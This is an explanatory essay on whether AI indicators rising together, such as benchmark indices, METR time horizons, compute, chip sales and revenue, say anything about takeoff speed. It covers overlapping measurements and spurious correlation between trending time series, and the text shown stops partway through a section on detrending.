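# Can co-trending AI indicators tell us anything about the speed of takeoff?

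## Which AI indicators are rising together, and what is takeoff speed?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so people who want to estimate its speed look at indicators. These are published data series that track AI over time, such as benchmark scores, usage, company revenue and the computing power in data centres. All of these have climbed steeply in recent years.

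A common argument holds that AI indicators rising together must end in a fast takeoff because they reinforce each other: better models attract more paying users, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips train better models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes this joint rise as "unprecedented exponential growth across multiple dimensions". It reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Both are much faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

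The argument contains three claims:

- The indicators move together.
- They cause one another to rise.
- The causation is strong enough to make growth speed up.

Published data can show that the indicators rise together. Showing that they drive one another takes more, such as a record of what companies did with their revenue, or a case where an outside event moved one indicator and another followed. Showing that growth will speed up requires an estimate of how strong the links are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and they note that most technologies arguably have one. In their models, growth fades if the loop is weak and speeds up only if the loop is above a certain strength. They roughly calculate that today's AI loops are below that threshold but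 strengthening. So even if the indicators rise together and drive one another, that alone is no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

### What people mean by takeoff speed

Takeoff speed most commonly refers to the time between two milestones in AI ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two such milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, they expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave a 35–65% chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. If both arrived on that schedule, the gap between them would be about a year at most.

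When takeoff begins is a separate question from how fast it proceeds, though people often confuse the two. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats them separately. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had just estimated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Davidson took that estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still get in the way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses the same estimate and writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". That extrapolation assumes the compounding that the claim about growth speeding up has to establish.

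Economists tend to use "takeoff" to mean a sharp rise in economic growth instead. O'Neill and colleagues collect scenarios that range from world output rising a few per cent over a decade to "explosive" growth, which is faster than exponential. This kind of takeoff need not coincide with the other kind. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the quality-adjusted output of the American AI sector grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Growth in the American economy as a whole stayed moderate over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this gap could persist: AI systems might improve rapidly at the narrow job of improving AI but more slowly at most other valuable work.

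They also separate two ideas that "intelligence explosion" tends to blur. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI ability speeds up even when outside inputs such as researchers and computing power stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme mathematical path, on which ability goes to infinity in a finite time. A takeoff could be fast without being either of these. If far superhuman ability were a thousandfold improvement on some measure, that would be about ten doublings, and a series that doubled every month would get there in ten months without any increase in its growth rate.

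### Level, growth rate and acceleration

If an indicator is 100, 200, 400 and 800 in four successive years, its level in the last year is 800. Its growth rate, the proportional change per year, is a constant 100% because the value doubles each year. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, so this series has none. Steady exponential growth is easily mistaken for acceleration because the yearly gains get bigger (100, then 200, then 400) and the line gets steeper on a chart with a linear scale.

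A logarithmic chart removes the illusion. On its vertical axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. In symbols, a series that starts at *y*₀ and multiplies by *g* each year has the value *y*₀*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Taking logarithms gives

log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* · log *g*

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log *g*. For the series above, the base-10 logarithms are 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9.

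Now suppose the readings had been 100, 200, 500 and 1,500. The yearly multiples are 2, 2.5 and 3, so growth is accelerating and the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. Readings of 100, 300, 750 and 1,500 start and end at the same values and also show larger gains every year, so both lines look steep on an ordinary chart. But the second series has multiples of 3, 2.5 and 2, which means its growth rate is falling.

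Real AI data can follow the same pattern as the doubling series. Korinek and McKelvey put American spending on AI computing at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. The second yearly increase, $129 billion, is more than twice the first, but the growth rate fell slightly, from 145.0% to 142.3%. The physical computing power behind that spending grew by 211.9% and then by 213.9%. Two growth rates are far too few to establish that growth is steady, but they show that an indicator can rise very quickly with little change in its growth rate.

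Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, uses a model's results on many benchmarks to estimate a single score for its ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index already behaves like a logarithmic scale and its zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a model with a score of 165 is 10% more able than one with 150. The equivalent of a growth rate is the number of points gained per year, and acceleration means a rise in that number.

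### The indicators and their latest growth rates

Epoch AI publishes most of the series that people cite. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), covers ability, training compute (the computing power used to train models) and chip sales, while its short analyses, *Data Insights*, cover total computing capacity, company spending and some signs of usage. Epoch AI (2026) also gives a rough level for revenue, putting the combined 2025 total for AI companies at tens of billions of dollars. The remaining measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR (2026) published the doubling time in the table.

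| Indicator | Growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models | 14 points a year | since September 2024 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Time horizon, 50% success | doubles every 131 days (about 7× a year) | since 2023 | METR, January 2026 |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× a year | since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | since 2024 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
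| AI computing capacity | 2.6× | one year | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Company spending on computing | Anthropic 4× a year, OpenAI 3× | to late 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Revenue of AI companies | level only: tens of billions of dollars | 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Usage: mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI | from 4% to 25% | April to August 2026 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

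Every indicator in the table is rising, but the rates are hard to compare, partly because some indicators are flows and others are stocks. Quarterly chip sales, for example, are a flow that adds to the stock of installed chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put that stock at more than the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s. When a flow keeps multiplying by the same factor, the stock eventually grows at nearly the same rate, so the 2.5× for sales and the 2.6× for capacity are consistent. Growth rates also depend on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× over the same year in which capacity grew 2.6×.

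The period measured matters even more. METR's doubling time is 131 days (about 7× a year) for the years since 2023, but 197 days (about 3.6× a year) over the whole record. Short windows can give annual rates that nobody should expect to see. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. The preprint figures come from an equally short window and track only one academic field, so they are a poor substitute for a count of users.

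Each figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current set of tasks, because the best models now succeed at nearly all of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, so an indicator can become least reliable during a takeoff, when it would be of most interest.

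The growth rates have not all moved in the same direction, either. Gains on the ECI sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's fitted trend for the best reasoning models is 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models released between March 2023 and February 2025. Growth in chip sales, however, slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. The indicators therefore "move together" in the sense that they are all rising, but it is doubtful that their growth rates do.

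### Three readings of the joint rise

On one reading, the indicators form a coupled system in which each drives the next. Part of this is easy to document. Epoch AI observes that fast growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Davidson describes a second loop, through research instead of money, in which a more capable model does more research, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a more capable model.

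Coupling can also hold growth back. The two companies' computing power can now grow faster than the world's total because others own most of it. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world can make. That could slow model ability and revenue together, since yearly investment is already approaching $1 trillion and would have to accelerate further to keep up.

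Indicators could also rise together because of a common cause, an outside factor that raises several of them even if they don't affect one another. Cheaper computing is an obvious candidate. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and that makes it cheaper to train models and serve them to customers. Enthusiastic investors could have a similar effect by paying for data centres and for free or discounted products at the same time. Better algorithms are a common cause of higher scores and wider use if human researchers find them, but they are part of a feedback loop if AI systems do.

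A sharp fall in revenue for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession, should have different effects under the coupled system and the common cause. If revenue pays for the chips that improve the models, the models' progress should slow some time later. If cheap computing was raising both revenue and ability, progress should continue much as before.

The remaining reading is that these trends are separate and happen to rise together. Chip designers improve their products for their own reasons, a new tool spreads through universities as earlier tools did, and benchmark scores climb as laboratories refine their methods. Any two series that rise steadily for a few years will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

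Different pairs of indicators may well need to be interpreted differently. A company's revenue and its spending on chips have an obvious financial connection. The price of computing and the share of mathematicians who acknowledge AI in their preprints may have a common cause, or they may only be moving in the same direction.

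## Are the indicators measured independently of one another?

Two indicators can also agree because of how researchers compile them. If both come from scoring the same models on similar tasks, or one is calculated from the other, they will move together whatever is happening in the world. The two measures of ability are the best place to start, because they appear to confirm each other independently.

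### From benchmark scores to ECI points

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. As Epoch AI explains, bad and very bad models both score about 0%, while good and very good ones both score about 100%, so the benchmark separates only the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, and the ECI uses their approach. Each model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve:

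expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. The same increase takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

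The benchmarks are "stitched" together through the models they share. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links the two models, and through them the easy and hard tests. A computer then calculates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved in November 2026 to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Because all the values are calculated together, new results for some models can slightly change the index scores of others.

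The size of a point is a convention. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had set GPT-5 at 170, the recent trend would be 28 points a year instead of 14, even though the models would be the same. A doubling of the trend would appear as a doubling on either scale.

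The choice of curve matters more for acceleration. With a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, which could slightly bend a straight trend or straighten a slightly curved one.

However, the ECI calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so if the ECI rises with either of them, that relation is not built into the formula.

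### How METR fits a time horizon

foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sets out the procedure in three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks. They estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that length of time. The point where that chance falls to 50%, or another chosen level, gives the time horizon. The curve is again logistic:

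chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. This is the ECI formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. But METR gets difficulty from human working time, while Epoch AI gets it from the models' scores.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's suite had few very long tasks, and that the human working times for many of those were estimated rather than measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

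The two measures cover many of the same models and similar kinds of work. METR's main suite consists largely of software tasks, while the ECI includes coding benchmarks and, according to Ho and colleagues, probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Progress may be slower in other fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Both measures could miss a weakness like that.

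To check how closely the two measures agree, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both scores. When they tested the line on the rest, it accounted for 85% of the variation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rule of thumb, dating from the launch of the index, that five ECI points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, the same rate as METR's doubling time of 131 days. It is reassuring that two teams using different tasks rank models similarly, but the two growth rates are nearly the same number in different units.

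### Could one artefact explain the 2024 speed-up in both?

Both measures show faster progress from some point in 2024, but they may not confirm each other, because a single fault in measurement could have produced both results. Researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around 2024, just as companies released reasoning models that were especially good at such work. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones did, steady improvement can look like acceleration once models reach the newer tests.

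METR's suite also joins two groups of tasks. The shortest tasks are single software actions, and the longer ones need many actions in a row. If a model's reliability on a single action rises from 95% to 98%, its score on one-step tasks rises by three percentage points, but its score on tasks that need 20 successful steps rises from 36% to 67%. So the same improvement has a much larger effect on scores once models have mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. Fitting a curve with one steepness to both groups may turn this larger effect into faster growth in the time horizon.

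The ECI should handle sharper tests, since it estimates a slope for each benchmark. But this works fully only if a single ability underlies all the scores and every benchmark follows the same shape of curve. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If the mix of tests shifts towards coding and mathematics, models that specialise in them will rise on the index faster than they improve at everything else.

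Epoch AI replies that other measures sped up too. It compared four and found that the ECI, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks clearly accelerated at around the time reasoning models appeared, while WeirdML did not. The three that accelerated are not fully independent, because the mathematics benchmarks are also inputs to the ECI, and most of those benchmarks are recent. WeirdML avoids the problem of joining tests together, but it is a single benchmark in one field. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

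This means that the ECI and the time horizon only weakly corroborate each other. It doesn't rule out a real acceleration in coding and mathematics, which a new training method would readily explain.

### Records and filled-in gaps

Charts of AI ability often show only the best score so far, as Epoch AI does when it measures the trend in the ECI. A series like this can never fall. If 100 models were released one after another, with scores that varied at random and no progress at all, about five of them on average would set a record (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/100 is about 5.2), so the line would still climb. An unrelated series of records would climb too, and the two would correlate.

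Measurement errors add to this, because a model that scores too high by luck may set a record that stays in the series until a later model beats it. If nothing is improving, records become rarer over time, so the effect is much too small to explain 14 points a year. A more serious problem is that the best-so-far line hides setbacks. If a shortage of chips led to a run of disappointing models, the line would go flat instead of falling, and a brief setback might not show at all.

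Interpolation, or filling in values between known ones, causes a different problem. A Hacker News discussion, meetpateltech's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation* (2026), collects Anthropic's announcements of its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in mid-February 2026, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts it at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October.

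That is six revenue readings in ten months. A daily chart that assumed steady growth between readings would have about 300 points but only five growth rates. A statistical test that treated those points as 300 observations would greatly understate the uncertainty. The filled-in value for March also depends on the figure announced in April, so the daily series can't show whether revenue moved before or after another indicator. Measures of ability have similar gaps between model releases.

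### Computing power worked out from money

No public meter records how much computing power the AI industry has. Researchers infer it from things such as chip sales, shipments and company spending. An estimate that starts from spending uses a simple relation:

computing power bought = spending × computing power per dollar

If computing power is estimated from spending and computing power per dollar improves at a steady rate, every jump or dip in spending reappears in the estimate. The two series will then correlate almost perfectly, even if the spending figures are wrong. Counting chips makes the estimate less dependent on spending. Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Even so, chip counts and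 spending remain linked, because one company's shipments are another company's purchases.

Dividing the total among AI companies requires further assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the capacity each developer uses, including what it rents, and leaves out capacity its parent company rents to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes estimates for individual developers as more tentative than the institute's standard data.

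Estimates of the computing power used to train a given model are even less reliable, because companies usually keep it secret. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had made a similar correction earlier, telling a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025).

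Such errors can arise when an estimate brings prices into a series that looks purely technical. In the comments on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Nesov's reasoning also had to fit the profit margins that Anthropic might earn from running the models. After the company's statement, Nesov halved the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

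How the errors affect a correlation between computing power and ability depends on their pattern. If every estimate were three times too high, the correlation would be unchanged, because all the points on a logarithmic chart would move sideways by the same distance. Random errors would usually weaken it. If the estimates are too high mainly for the newest models, computing power will seem to have grown faster than it did, and each tenfold increase will seem to have produced a smaller gain in ability. If an analyst assumes that a very good model must have used a lot of computing power, part of the correlation comes from that assumption.

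*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The relation in its title could change considerably with better estimates. It also includes the effect of better algorithms, which arrived over the same years. Ho and colleagues try to separate the two with the equation

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the effect of more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They put *k* at 0.168 and the yearly rise in *b* at 0.297. Overstating the newest model's training compute by a factor of three would therefore understate *b* by 0.168 × log 3, or about 0.18. That is more than seven months of algorithmic progress credited to chips. The central values are themselves rough, since *k* comes from three families of Llama models that gave very different answers.

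Kaplan's correction is therefore evidence that algorithms play a larger role, at least at Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan draws the same conclusion and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of a model's capabilities. His statement covers only Claude models, so it is not a reason to scale down every company's figures by the same amount.

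### How many separate pieces of information are there?

Of the eight or so series on the usual dashboard, the ECI and time horizons mostly measure the same thing. Chip sales, capacity and spending also overlap, because all three track chip purchases. Revenue is measured more independently, especially now that Anthropic reports it in financial filings, and usage can be too if someone counts users or documents directly.

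That leaves roughly four separate pieces of information: ability, investment in computing, revenue and usage. Training compute could be a fifth if companies published it, but outside estimates are too uncertain to include. The count is a judgement about how people make the measurements, so it could be off by one or two.

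## Why do unrelated rising series correlate?

AI ability, investment, revenue and usage would correlate strongly even if each were measured perfectly from its own source and none of them affected any other. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and is high when two series tend to be above their own averages at the same times. Any two series that rise steadily are below their averages in the early years and above them in the later ones, so *r* is close to +1 whatever made them rise.

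The usual statistical tests for ruling out coincidence don't catch this, and tend to give what looks like overwhelming evidence of a connection. Economists call the result a spurious regression, a fitted relation between unrelated series that looks strong because both trend or wander.

### Yule's playing cards

Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against getting a correlation that high by chance from 46 unrelated pairs of readings were many millions to one. Yule called the correlation "simply sheer nonsense", although he granted that an enthusiast could attribute both declines to the progress of science.

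The test assumes that each reading is independent of the others. But one year's death rate is usually close to the previous year's, so 46 yearly readings contain much less information than 46 independent ones.

To find out which kinds of series produce misleading correlations, Yule generated random numbers between −9 and +9 by drawing playing cards and, later, numbered shotgun-cartridge wads. He built three kinds of series from these numbers, and for each kind he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten values.

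| How Yule built the series | Correlations stronger than ±0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 4 of 600 |
| Random walks (running totals of random numbers) | 71 of 600 |
| Running totals whose changes also persist | 349 of 600 |

He reused some stretches in the first and last rows, so those counts are rough, but they differ greatly. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus an independent shock. In the last row, each change also depends on the one before it, so a rising series tends to keep rising. AI indicators look most like the last row, because one year of growth has usually followed another. Yule's series fell as often as they rose, so about half of the strong correlations were negative, whereas strong correlations between series that only rise would be positive.

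### Granger and Newbold's random walks

Economists kept publishing relations of this sort for decades. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, used computer simulations to test how often the standard method finds a relation where none exists. The method fits a line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, and divides the slope *b* by its estimated error to get a t-statistic. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and the method's assumptions hold, the t-statistic should be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

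In "Spurious Regressions in Econometrics" (1974), Granger and Newbold generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The t-statistic was larger in size than 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, in 77 of the 100 trials. Its average size was 4.5, compared with the 0.8 or so expected if the test were valid for such series. A 5% error rate would have required a threshold of about 11.

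In a second set of simulations, using five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables instead of one raised the share of false findings from 76% to 96%. The average adjusted R², the share of the variation that the fitted relation accounts for after correcting for the number of variables, rose from 0.26 to 0.59. Someone who tries to explain benchmark scores with computing power, revenue, spending and usage all at once has much the same problem.

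Granger and Newbold pointed out a warning sign, which is a high R² together with a low Durbin-Watson statistic. If *e*ₜ is the gap between the fitted line and the actual value at time *t*, the statistic is

*d* = Σ(*e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁)² / Σ*e*ₜ²

The Durbin-Watson statistic, *d*, is close to 2 when successive gaps between the fitted line and the data are unrelated, and close to 0 when each gap resembles the one before. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one random walk as the explanatory variable, *d* averaged 0.32. The most extreme published equation they had seen had an R² of 0.99 and a *d* of 0.093, so the line ran above the data for long stretches and then below it for long stretches. They concluded that such an equation is wrongly specified, however high its R².

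### Why a longer record does not help

More data normally exposes a coincidence. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that the opposite happens here: the t-statistic never settles down, and grows without limit as the sample gets larger. The reason is visible when the t-statistic is written in terms of the correlation *r* and the number of readings *n*:

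*t* = *r* √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

When readings are independent, chance correlations shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, which cancels the √*n* in the formula and keeps *t* small. But the correlation *r* between two independent random walks doesn't shrink as *n* grows. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, give its standard deviation in very long samples as about 0.49, so a correlation of 0.5 is unremarkable. Yet it gives a t-statistic of 4 with 50 readings, 8 with 200 and 26 with 2,000.

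The correlation doesn't shrink as the series get longer, because a shock to a random walk stays in every later value. As Zhu and Xie explain, the added readings depend on the earlier ones, so they aren't independent evidence. A 2,000-step walk drawn at the same size as a 100-step walk looks similar, with a few long swings. If two walks happen to swing the same way, they correlate.

Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, have the same problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of independent walks with 2,000 steps. About 40% of the ordinary correlations were stronger than ±0.5, and the usual tests for rank correlation gave a false positive about 94% of the time. For Spearman's rank correlation, the standard cutoff at that length is 0.044, but a 5% false-positive rate for random walks would require a cutoff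 of 0.81.

### Fixed trends and drifting walks

The random walks in these simulations had no built-in direction. AI indicators do, and there are two simple ways to describe a series that keeps rising. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the indicator and *g* its average growth per period, they are

fixed trend plus noise: *y*ₜ = *a* + *gt* + *e*ₜ

random walk with drift: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *g* + *e*ₜ

A fixed trend and a drifting walk respond differently to a shock. Suppose a shortage holds down chip sales for a quarter. With a fixed trend, sales return to the old line once the shortage ends. With a drifting walk, they resume growing at the old average rate but from a lower level, with no tendency to return to the old line.

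Fixed trends and random walks with drift both produce stronger spurious correlations than random walks without drift. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) shows that the correlation between two trending series tends to +1 or −1 as the record gets longer, even if their shocks are unrelated. Over *T* years, the variance due to the trend grows as *T*², while the variance of accumulated shocks grows as *T* and that of ordinary noise stays constant, so the trend eventually accounts for almost all the variance. Doubling the length of the record multiplies the t-statistic by about 1.4 for walks without drift, by 2 for walks with drift and by 2.8 for fixed trends.

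Johansen also shows that the slope of the fitted line tends to the ratio of the two growth rates, which is easy to mistake for an elasticity (the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input). For example, suppose training compute grows about 5× a year and METR's time horizon grows about 3.6× a year, its rate over the whole record. Compute then takes about 1.4 years to grow tenfold, and in that time the horizon grows about sixfold. So a regression would associate ten times the compute with about six times the task length, even if compute had no effect on ability. That is close to the relation in the title *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. Compute probably does raise ability, but we can't tell by how much from two growth rates.

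Real series rarely fit either equation exactly, but they can still produce spurious correlations. Ventosa-Santaulària's *Spurious Regression* (2009) lists several processes that cause them, including random walks with and without drift, series with very long memories, and trends that change slope. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found them even in series that return slowly to a stable average.

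### Two unrelated series that triple every year

Suppose two indicators, A and B, each triple every year for four years. Each reading contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural-log units, so a typical reading is about a third too high or a quarter too low. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B, and neither indicator affects the other.

Tripling adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the logarithm each year. Readings spread evenly over *T* years have a variance in time of *T*²/12, which is 1.33 for four years. The two variances are therefore

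trend: (ln 3)² × 1.33 = 1.61

noise: 0.3² = 0.09

Correlation is the variation that the two series have in common divided by the total variation in each (which is the same for A and B here). They have only the trend in common, so

*r* = 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.09) = 0.95

The same calculation for other lengths of record shows how the false result gets stronger:

| Years of data | Trend variance | Noise variance | Correlation |
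|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 6.44 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Taking readings more often within the same four years leaves the correlation at about 0.95 but makes it look more certain. The t-statistic is about 11 with quarterly readings and 20 with monthly ones. The correlation can also be high when the growth rates differ. If B grew by only 50% a year, the correlation over four years would still be about 0.82.

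Granger and Newbold's warning sign, a low Durbin-Watson statistic, would not appear in this case. The noise in each reading is independent of the last, so the gaps around the fitted line are almost uncorrelated from one reading to the next, and the statistic comes out close to 2, the value expected when there is no such correlation. A normal Durbin-Watson statistic is therefore no reason to trust a relation between two rising series.

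### Straight lines in published AI data

Published AI data gives plenty of examples of such trends. O'Neill and colleagues assembled 298 AI-related series and fitted straight lines to their logarithms to estimate doubling times. They kept the fits that had an R² of at least 0.50 and a reasonably precise, positive doubling time. That left 158, from which they chose 12 to present. Nine of the 12 have an R² above 0.9. These are five of them:

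| Series | Doubling time | R² | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia computing power installed worldwide | 9.8 months | 1.00 | 24 |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5.3 months | 0.98 | 47 |
| AI patents granted worldwide | 30.4 months | 0.95 | 14 |
| New industrial robots installed in China | 37.0 months | 0.94 | 13 |
| Length of task completed at 80% success | 6.8 months | 0.88 | 32 |

The R² values are high partly because the selection removed poor fits. Each value measures only how closely a series follows its own trend line over time. Even so, the values are enough to predict a strong correlation between almost any pair. If the departures from two trend lines are unconnected, the correlation between the series is the square root of the product of their R² values. For AI patents and Chinese robots, that is √(0.95 × 0.94), or about 0.94. A correlation of 0.94 between them would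 therefore add nothing to what the two trend lines already show.

A fit like this does support an average growth rate over the period. Phillips, in *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, later argued that regressions on trending series can be valid descriptions even when the series are independent, and a doubling time is a useful description. But its margin of error may be too small. O'Neill and colleagues give a 95% interval of 9.5 to 10.1 months for the doubling of installed Nvidia computing power, using a formula that treats departures from the line as independent. Most chips installed in one quarter are still there in the next, so a departure in one quarter carries over into later ones.

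In the tripling example, with 48 monthly readings and noise that fades at once, four years of data would put the growth rate between about 2.8× and 3.2× a year. If shocks accumulated instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over a year, the range would be about 2.2× to 4.0×, and more frequent readings would not narrow it.

A high R² can't establish that growth is steady, either. If an indicator's growth sped up evenly over four years, from 2× a year to 4.5×, a straight line through its logarithm would still have an R² of 0.99. An analyst has to look for acceleration in the pattern of small departures from the line.

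### Detrending and differencing

Detrending means fitting a trend to each series, subtracting it and correlating what is left. This works well in the tripling example because only the independent noise remains, and with 48 readings its correlation should usually fall between about −0.3 and +0.3. Statisticians used the idea before Yule's card experiments. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes how Hooker compared deviations in the marriage rate with deviations in foreign trade for 1861–95 and found that marriages followed trade by about a third of a year, a delay that the trends alone could not have shown.

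Detrending depends on choosing the right trend, and Phillips notes in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that theory offers little guidance on which to choose. If two unrelated indicators both sped up in 2024, subtracting a straight line from each would leave values above zero at the ends and below zero in the middle, so the two sets of leftovers would correlate. Random walks cause a similar problem because they still wander after a straight line is subtracted.

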